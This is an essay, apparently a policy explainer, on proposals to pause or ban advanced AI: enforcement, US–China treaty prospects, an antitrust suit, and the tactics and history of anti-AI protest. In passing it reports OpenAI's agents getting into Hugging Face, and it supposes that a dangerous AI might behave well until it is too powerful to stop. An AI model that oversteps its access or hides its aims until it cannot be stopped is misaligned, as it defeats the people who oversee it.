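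A government could end most use of AI without searching anyone's home. Most people who use chatbots use ones that run in companies' data centres, and the government could close those services fairly easily. Hospitals and employers would mostly obey the law. Private copies would remain, but they would improve more slowly without new models from large developers. That might satisfy a campaigner who wanted AI to become rare, but the "total elimination" that Bill Weinberg demands would require much more.

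| Demand | What enforcers would have to find | Whether they would have to control private computers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Building sites | No |
| Ban on police facial recognition | Searches by police forces and their contractors | No |
| Pause on advanced AI | Large groups of chips, and what they are doing | No, while training stays expensive |
| Permanent superintelligence ban | Large training runs, and any stolen or leaked system | Probably not at first, but more likely as training gets cheaper |
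| Stop AI's limit of 10¹² operations | Almost any useful neural network | Yes |
| Total abolition | Every copy of every model | Yes |

A pause is therefore much easier to enforce than abolition. The permanent ban is between the two, partly because the Sanders-Casar bill would also prohibit possessing systems with certain dangerous traits. If someone leaked such a system onto the internet, the government would have the same problem as with any other downloaded model.

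### Whether a national halt would help China

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. In the strongest version of this argument, advanced AI helps a country find security holes, design weapons and build still better AI, so a lead of a few months could become permanent. According to Chhabra, China lags meaningfully only in computing power, so an American halt would leave America's main advantage unused while Chinese chip makers caught up. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, argued against Sanders's data-centre bill on similar grounds, adding that China would spend $70 billion on new data centres in a single year.

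A halt in one country might not make anyone safer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, says that China would not stop if the United States did, so the underlying risks would remain. A superintelligence that could kill everyone would endanger Americans as much if it were built in Shanghai as in San Francisco. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if the United States keeps its lead in computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that lead, but a country that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation.

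The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy. The United States could therefore pause for a while and speed up again before losing its lead. The group also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it.

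On these figures, the argument from rivalry is fairly weak against a six-month pause. It is much stronger against a permanent ban that only the United States observes, since the AI Futures Project itself thinks a national slowdown could gain at most about a year. Because that estimate is rough, a president who wanted to resume just in time would need good intelligence about secret Chinese projects, and might reasonably resume early to be safe.

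### Prospects for a treaty

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want other countries to join, and quotes PauseAI, which mainly asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. The best argument that such a treaty is possible is that neither the American nor the Chinese government would benefit from a system it couldn't control. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is useful to the country that owns it, a superintelligence that obeyed nobody would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as much as the American government. The two countries also lead the field by a wide margin, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger for some years.

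The United States and China began to cooperate on AI in 2026, though not on limiting it. In September they agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese text calls the talks the AI Dialogue.

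US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

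None of this limits which models either country may train. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi asked for coordination on safety at the Shenzhen summit, while Trump opposed global rules. New American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be easier to reach than a ban, and it would let both countries test whether inspections work before relying on them.

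In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, describes their task as assessing evidence and building agreement. A treaty would need an organisation with much stronger powers, including the right to enter a data centre.

### Nuclear weapons, blinding lasers and the ozone layer

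The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it hasn't removed any warheads. Supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, and campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't rely on such a slow change in attitudes.

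The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has been more successful. It prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and governments agreed to it before armies had used such weapons widely. China had already shown one at an arms fair, but it and the United States later joined the ban, and armies do not appear to have adopted these weapons since. The ban is part of the same UN convention under which talks on autonomous weapons have stalled, so rivals can reach agreement there. But they gave up far less than they would by banning advanced AI, because they kept their lasers for aiming and measuring distance and had other ways to win battles.

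The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restrained a valuable industry and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and the next year another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell. This is good evidence that a treaty can survive cheating if other countries can detect it from outside. Satellites and power records might reveal very large data centres, but a training run emits no distinctive chemical that other countries could trace. Industry also had substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, which made compliance much cheaper.

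### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies could agree to slow down without a treaty or a law, but they might be sued for it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that subscriptions lose value when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

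The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Stokel-Walker reported that the other leaders supported Amodei's idea but did not help work out the details, and publicly approving of an essay does not amount to an agreement. Amodei had recognised the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

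The suit is compatible with a government ban. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. A law that required every company to stop would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

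### Medicine, science and productivity

ITIF published its statement on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, improve productivity and lower costs for families. He wanted safety research to continue alongside development. He considered AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks still speculative.

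That comparison is a little unfair to supporters of a halt. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, many of which would stay in use during a pause. Both the benefits and the risks of systems that nobody has built yet are speculative. Castro's point is stronger if, as Reason believes, the bill's rules on dangerous traits would also remove today's leading models.

A halt could also delay enormous benefits from AI. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying an advance that would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths would lead to about 100,000 deaths for each year of delay. That is far fewer than the 80 million expected deaths from a 1 per cent risk of extinction, so a halt that removed the risk would be worth the delay even if it lasted for centuries. But someone who expected advanced AI to prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths would reach the opposite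 conclusion after about three years. Nobody has good evidence for any of these percentages. The calculation is mainly useful for showing why people who expect the most from AI can be either the strongest supporters of a halt or its strongest opponents.

Supporters of a halt reply that narrow systems could continue. Casar himself is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its developers win a Nobel Prize in 2024, can't hold a conversation or write a computer virus. ESM3, a much larger protein model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the bill's threshold for advanced AI. Hospitals could also keep the software that helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers.

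Exempting narrow systems from a ban would protect many medical tools, but it would do less to protect research as a whole. General-purpose models now write scientists' software and solve research problems in mathematics, and no collection of narrow systems could easily replace them. Scientists could keep using existing models during a pause, but they would lose whatever better ones would have added. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, since a model that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin. Abolitionists can't defend a ban by pointing to this exemption, because they would give up narrow systems too.

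The effect on productivity would depend on how governments enforced the halt. If companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, as in the strictest version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, they could keep earning money and might lower their prices. A sudden international halt could be much more expensive. The group warns that without better monitoring equipment, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips, because inspectors could not otherwise be sure that nobody was training a new model. Hospitals, schools and businesses would then lose access to services they already use. Governments could avoid much of this disruption by developing the equipment before they needed it, whether or not they agreed to a pause.

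## Whether radical demands and disruptive protest help

Opponents of AI disagree about how to build the lasting public support that a ban would need. Some think small reforms protect people now and give campaigners the strength to win larger ones. Others think reforms make a harmful technology acceptable and leave people with less reason to end it. Opponents also disagree about whether blockades and other disruptive protests win people over or put them off.

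### Reform or abolition

Reformers can point to the American actors' union, which accepted fairly weak terms on synthetic performers in 2023 and tightened them in its next contract. A group that rejects anything short of abolition also has little to offer someone whose employer plans to introduce AI next month.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, many voters apparently preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. This gives abolitionists some reason to worry about reform, because the ban would probably lose many of its supporters if Congress passed such standards. Reformers can answer that these supporters mainly wanted protection, which the standards would provide.

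Some radicals avoid the dilemma by supporting only certain reforms. In the 1960s the philosopher André Gorz distinguished reforms that help a system run smoothly from "non-reformist reforms", which give people more power to change it. By this test, an abolitionist could support a ban on police facial recognition but not a project to make the software fairer. Developer licensing is harder to classify, because it lets the government refuse dangerous models but also gives approved ones an official endorsement.

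### Waiting for accidents or unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred examine this dilemma for a ban on risky AI research. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing AI accidents also prevents the warnings that might persuade people to support a ban. If only a ban can save humanity, safety work could therefore make extinction more likely.

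Older movements have had the same argument. Sterri and Skjelbred mention socialists who feared that social democratic reforms would pacify the working class, and civil rights activists who feared that gradual progress would make them lose momentum. Opponents of all animal farming worry that better conditions put "a friendly face" on a practice they think should end.

Sterri and Skjelbred leave these historical questions open, and the record is mixed. Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to win workers away from socialism, but the Social Democrats received more votes than any other party in 1890. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began their bus boycott in 1955 by asking for fairer seating within segregation, and it ended with desegregated buses. The European Union's ban on battery cages for hens, which took full effect in 2012, fits the abolitionists'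 fears better. Europeans still eat plenty of eggs, though they might have eaten just as many without the ban.

Cappelen and his colleagues suggest letting some accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible for campaigners to expose people to serious harm for a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there would be no warning.

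Sterri and Skjelbred instead propose using unemployment to build support for a ban on AI. If AI replaced many workers quickly, labour movements in several countries might demand a ban together, with support from small businesses that also stood to lose. Slow job losses would be less useful, because people would have time to find other work or would blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

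They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious and warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, increase tension between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Any of these could make an international ban harder to reach. In the strategy's defence, they say that society already lets companies replace workers with machines, largely because almost everyone benefits in the long run. But workers' suffering is meant to produce the ban, whereas a company that automates to save money doesn't need its former workers to suffer.

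The strategy would also be hard to carry out. The AFL-CIO would have little reason to trust allies who had opposed the protections it wants for workers. Sterri and Skjelbred see this problem and suggest that some campaigners could speed up automation while others built the coalition, but they are unsure whether anyone could keep such a plan secret.

Deliberately making things worse may be unnecessary. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Opposition to data centres spread across the United States in 2026 without mass unemployment.

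### What 43 disputes achieved

Pi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people challenge AI systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", which produced 296 results. They added cases from earlier research and news reports, removed duplicates and screened the 87 that remained. A case qualified only if identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable company or public body, so manifestos and general criticism didn't count. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones added nothing to their categories.

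They distinguish four levels of outcome.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Someone gets money or a corrected decision | Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare |
| System | The institution repairs or abandons the AI system | Britain dropped an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades |
| Structural | Laws, policies or services change | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s |
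| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing, or the dispute continues | AI companies did not pause after the open letter of 2023 |

Sixteen of the 43 cases led to the abandonment of a system or project, and six produced only symbolic change or none. The researchers chose well-documented cases and wanted variety, so these figures don't give a success rate.

Campaigners tended to win within a year when the harm was immediate, one institution was clearly responsible, and that institution had an easy alternative. The A-level dispute met all three conditions, and ministers switched to teachers' assessments within days. The 2023 pause letter met none of them, because it warned about future harm, addressed a whole industry and asked companies to give up the work they cared about most.

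Legal power seems to matter at least as much as moderation in whether a demand succeeds. The residents of Peculiar, Missouri, wanted no data centre at all and got their way. Their town controlled the zoning code, whereas nobody who signed the pause letter could make a company obey it.

Institutions fought back in six ways, which Pi and colleagues illustrate with these cases:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.
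- They denied or played down the harm. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which the charity later shut down.
- They questioned people's right to challenge them. Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a company based in New York.
- They defended the system. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level results "robust".
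- They kept information secret. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- They made small concessions or delayed. Idaho agreed to replace its formula in 2017 but still hadn't fully done so by 2026.

Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to collect evidence of harm early and to keep up the pressure after a court or company promises change. They also recommend arguing about fair procedure rather than technical details, which institutions know more about. Teachers in Houston argued about procedure when their school district assessed them with a secret algorithm. In a 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to challenge. This gave the teachers a much better chance of keeping their jobs, though an abolitionist could object that it left the scoring in place.

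### Google's two military contracts

In March 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 of them signed a petition against it and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

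Employees have had much less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have protested since 2021. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract prevents the companies from withdrawing in response to a boycott. Google could satisfy employees who opposed Maven by letting that contract expire, but it would have to break the Nimbus contract to leave. Google also fired dozens of employees after sit-ins in 2024.

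Even the protest against Project Maven succeeded only in part. For several years it changed what Google was willing to do, but it didn't stop the military from using AI. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Lessons from genetically modified crops

European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are a more encouraging precedent for opponents of AI. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, although GM food had caused no disaster. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people more suspicious of modern farming and genetics, though they had little to do with GM crops. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and the EU stopped approving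 new crops for several years.

Protests against genetically modified crops in Europe were often small. They succeeded partly because many people were already uneasy, Green parties held office in several countries, and national governments could act without waiting for the rest of Europe. Campaigners also had an obvious opponent in the seed company Monsanto, which probably made people angry more easily than a warning about an abstract risk would have. Some activists also destroyed trial crops. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but companies also had less reason to test crops they might not be allowed to sell.

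Only some of these lessons apply to AI. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients by switching suppliers, and shoppers lost almost nothing. OpenAI can't give up AI and remain the same business, and people who like chatbots would notice if they disappeared. A country could also keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever its neighbours did, but a pause on advanced AI needs rival countries to join. So the precedent is more useful to people who oppose a data centre or a particular use of AI than to those who want a worldwide halt.

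### The radical flank effect

A movement's radical wing can affect support for its moderate wing, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they make the whole movement look bad.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about two animal rights groups. One was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. The description of the other group varied. It wanted either better conditions on farms or for people to stop using animals altogether. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or much more extreme actions, such as blocking traffic and pouring animal blood on streets, with some members advocating violence.

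In one experiment, average support for a moderate group was 5.25 when another group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used moderate ones. In a second experiment, about climate groups, support for the moderate group rose similarly, from 69 to 73 on a different scale. Both differences are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the other group lost about four times as much support by using radical tactics as the moderate group gained.

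Radical demands worked even less well. Support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to all use of animals, and support for the moderate group did not clearly rise. If the same is true of opposition to AI, Stop AI's blockades might slightly help PauseAI, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not. Legislators may react differently from the public. For example, the bill to ban superintelligence may make Greg Casar's later "skinny bill" look like a compromise to them.

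The design of the experiments may have favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. People who hear about them weeks apart may remember only that both were animal rights activists.

The evidence from real protests is weaker. After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022, support for the moderate environmental group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. In Germany, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, news articles and comments at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less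 favourable, and neither change lasted.

Disruptive protest can also affect how people see the issue itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which participants had less sympathy for extreme protesters than for moderate ones. In one of the experiments, however, reading about the extreme protests made participants more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

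Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied press coverage and public opinion during Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign. The group got a great deal of attention but couldn't control what journalists wrote. Newspaper articles about it focused more often on disorder or crime than on climate change, and nearly a third of those in the *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots". Still, the protests made new oil and gas licences a more prominent political issue, and they didn't turn the public against climate policy. The effects on support for the climate movement and on the policing of protest were less clear.

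No comparable experiment on AI protest appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether Stop AI helps or harms more moderate groups. The effect could easily differ from the one in climate politics, because most people have probably never heard of Stop AI or PauseAI.

### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Marches carry the least risk, and people who would never break the law can join them. But they may get less attention than disruptive protests. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil received more press coverage that month, according to Berglund and colleagues.

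Blockades are more confrontational. Stop AI's members hoped their trial for blocking OpenAI's doors would put the threat of extinction before a jury. The jury was not persuaded that this fear justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Al Bawaba reported in *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) that Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old member of the group, went to jail for 14 days in August 2026. She used the publicity to urge AI company leaders to "regain your humanity", according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

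British juries have sometimes been more sympathetic. In 2000, a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had damaged a field of GM maize, after they argued that they were protecting nearby crops from its pollen. AI protesters who block a door for a few hours would find it much harder to convince a jury that they were protecting anyone from a system that doesn't exist yet.

*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours the same month before they were removed. Occupying a lobbying office makes the target clearer than blocking a road does, and causes less trouble for people unconnected to AI.

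Hunger strikes put the protester at much greater risk. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had left the group the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to Morgan (2026). Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Several news outlets covered the protests, but neither company responded.

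Trazzi had asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its rivals did the same. Hassabis said something fairly similar in Davos four months later, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

Hunger strikes have often worked best for prisoners, because a government is responsible for the people it locks up and may fear the blame if one dies. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who was fasting on the pavement outside, and it could meet his demand only by giving up its main aim.

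### The Stop AI crisis of November 2025

Stop AI nearly fell apart over whether to moderate its message. In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Under Hall, the group began to talk less about extinction and more about jobs, surveillance and other present harms. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, apparently thought the group was abandoning its message, and he walked out of a planning meeting in November.

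According to Morgan, Kirchner later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date. A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Members said they knew of no specific threat, and no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, so he has not given his own account.

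Stop AI put the safety of AI workers ahead of its own reputation by calling the police. It later held a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of everyone, including people who work at AI companies.

Some of Kirchner's friends thought the group's message had contributed to the crisis. They said he was under great stress and consumed by the idea that AI might hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Campaigners who believe a catastrophe is coming can't be expected to hide it, but they can avoid giving frightened people a date they have little evidence for.

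*Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) concludes that when protests keep failing, people can lose interest in the movement while becoming more willing to use radical tactics. This may be a reason for campaigns to pursue some demands they can win. The finding can't explain what happened to Kirchner, whose dispute with the group was also about leadership and money.

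### Violence

Police accuse a Texas man of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. In June they were investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July, and that new details had emerged about his mental health. No court had by then established his guilt or motive, so the attack is little evidence of where any group's demands lead.

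Violence would harm its victims and would be very unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe, although someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone might think it is justified. Several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and an attack on one executive or building would not stop the others. Simpson and colleagues note that movements usually lose public support when their members threaten violence or destroy property. Violence would also make it easier for governments to justify restrictions on peaceful protest.

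Violence could also hurt people who agree with the campaigners. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill to ban superintelligence. An attack on their offices would endanger them and make it harder for them to speak up.

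## Disputed descriptions of the opposition

Most people who oppose AI have never blocked an entrance or damaged property, but critics have called them Luddites, extremists and agents of China. Opponents also use unflattering names for AI's promoters. Most of these descriptions fit some people, and the disagreement is usually about how many.

### The Luddites and their name

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on frames, a type of machine already two centuries old. The knitters objected to employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They often smashed those employers' frames and left other employers' frames alone.

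Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to get rid of a machine that did their job. Their demand was closer to a ban on one use of a technology, while the knitters' demands resembled the rules that Hollywood's writers won in 2023. Unlike Anti-Tech Resistance, neither group wanted to end modern technology.

Trade unions were illegal in the Luddites' time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm later called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Some Luddites also attacked people, killing the mill owner William Horsfall in April 1812. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813.

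The Luddites lost, and their name became an insult for anyone who fears progress. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI a month earlier.

The best argument for calling opponents of AI Luddites is that textile machines made clothes much cheaper and helped make later generations richer. People who block AI today could be giving up similar gains. But British workers' wages grew slowly for decades after the Luddites' defeat, and many who lost their trade never benefited. This history supports protecting workers during the change as much as it supports ignoring their objections.

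Some critics of technology have adopted the name "Luddite". In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning wrote notes towards a neo-Luddite manifesto, which proposed dismantling nuclear and chemical technologies and genetic engineering, far more than the original Luddites wanted. The journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) stays closer to them and compares them with gig workers and artists. Teenagers in New York founded a Luddite Club to get away from their phones, and according to Weinberg it has since protested outside AI companies' offices.

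The name "Luddite" suits people who want to ask who profits from a machine rather than how capable it is. It is also risky, because the Luddites' history includes a murder and most listeners know the insult better than the history.

### "Anti-AI"

Several readers objected when Transformer published its guide to protest groups in November 2025. One asked for a different title and wrote that PauseAI was a group for AI regulation and safety. Another wrote that PauseAI's members were "anti-AGI", which was "COMPLETELY different", and that the people who called them anti-AI were usually lobbyists for big technology companies. On 28 November Transformer updated the guide to clarify that the groups did not all oppose every form of AI.

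PauseAI's FAQ describes most of its members as techno-optimists, many of whom were excited about AI until they came to see it as a threat to humanity. "Anti-AGI" is more accurate than "anti-AI", but it is also imperfect because people disagree about whether today's most powerful systems already count as artificial general intelligence.

Pull The Plug rejects the label for a different reason. Its *About Us* states that the group is neither against technology nor anti-AI, and that it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". The member who built the website adds that he did so without using AI. This is consistent with the group's position, since someone can avoid a product and still want other people to have a vote on it.

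Journalists have some reason to use the label "anti-AI". They need short headlines, the groups sometimes march together, and the moralisation study found that people who object morally to one use of AI tend to object to others. The label also fits a few people well, such as Weinberg, who wants AI totally eliminated.

The label "anti-AI" can cover both Weinberg and a trade union, though they want different things. In April 2026 Axios reported that union leaders were escalating their "anti-AI rhetoric". It described, among other demands, a call by Teamsters president Sean O'Brien for the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. If Congress passed that rule, it would meet O'Brien's demand but achieve almost nothing Weinberg wants, because the cars would still run on AI.

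A robotaxi company can therefore bargain with the Teamsters but not with Weinberg, and describing both as anti-AI obscures this difference. Weinberg recognizes it. He calls strikes against replacement by AI "a significant glimmer of hope", but wants the movements against it to go further. A description such as "a union that wants drivers in robotaxis" is more precise and only a few words longer.

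### Moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that public fear of AI resembles a moral panic and that AI companies benefit from it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described such panics in 1972, after British newspapers had exaggerated fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, the press exaggerates a fairly minor event, public figures condemn the people involved, experts offer remedies, and new laws often outlast the fear.

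AI is unusual in that many of the most alarming warnings about it come from the people who sell it. Luccioni and LaCroix think executives gain from this in several ways. Investors may assume that a product capable of destroying civilisation must be very powerful. Strict licensing could keep out smaller competitors. People who think of AI as an agent with a will of its own may also pay less attention to the company that made it. After OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI made the company's security failures look like quirks of the technology. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather apply ordinary negligence and product safety law.

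They argue that vague use of the term "AI" makes all this easier. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, as if these were one thing. Companies also use this vagueness to their advantage. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the programs that help most with climate research are usually small and don't generate text or pictures, so they do little to justify building enormous data centres to run chatbots.

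The argument about vagueness is convincing, but the argument about panic is weaker. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as involving outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. Yet they accept that the industry strains power grids, depletes water, exploits workers and takes creative work without permission, and they describe data-centre moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct reactions to such problems. The fear of extinction is the main remaining candidate for a moral panic, but nobody can show that it is excessive without first establishing how likely extinction is.

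There is also mixed evidence on whether alarm is good for business. On the Monday after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, stocks fell because investors expected less demand for chips and data-centre materials, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a warning without a call to slow down might have had the opposite effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms.

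Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that laws meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the term does not refer to a single kind of technology. That goes too far, because many of these laws define something narrower. New York's moratorium applies to data centres above a certain size, and the European Union's bans list particular practices. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves cite a British law on models that generate images of child sexual abuse as a good example. Their argument is still a reason to write careful definitions.

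The search for writers who use AI may be the paper's best example of a moral panic, although the paper doesn't analyse it as one. Amateur detectives search novels for signs of AI, and writers have lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs over suspicions of using it. Black and other non-white authors have suffered disproportionately. Software that claims to detect AI writing has also been biased against non-native English speakers. These cases are much closer to what Cohen described, because the people who suffer are often outsiders who may have done nothing wrong.

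### Chinese money and American money

Leslie Eastman, a writer for the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection, put the word "protests" in quotation marks when describing a march on OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. The article's title, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), implies that the merchandise is a sign that the fear is artificial. But printed T-shirts show only that someone organised the march, and almost every march is organised.

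A more serious charge is that a foreign government pays the protesters. In May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that opposition to data centres was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) found that many of the wealthy people promoting this theory had investments in AI.

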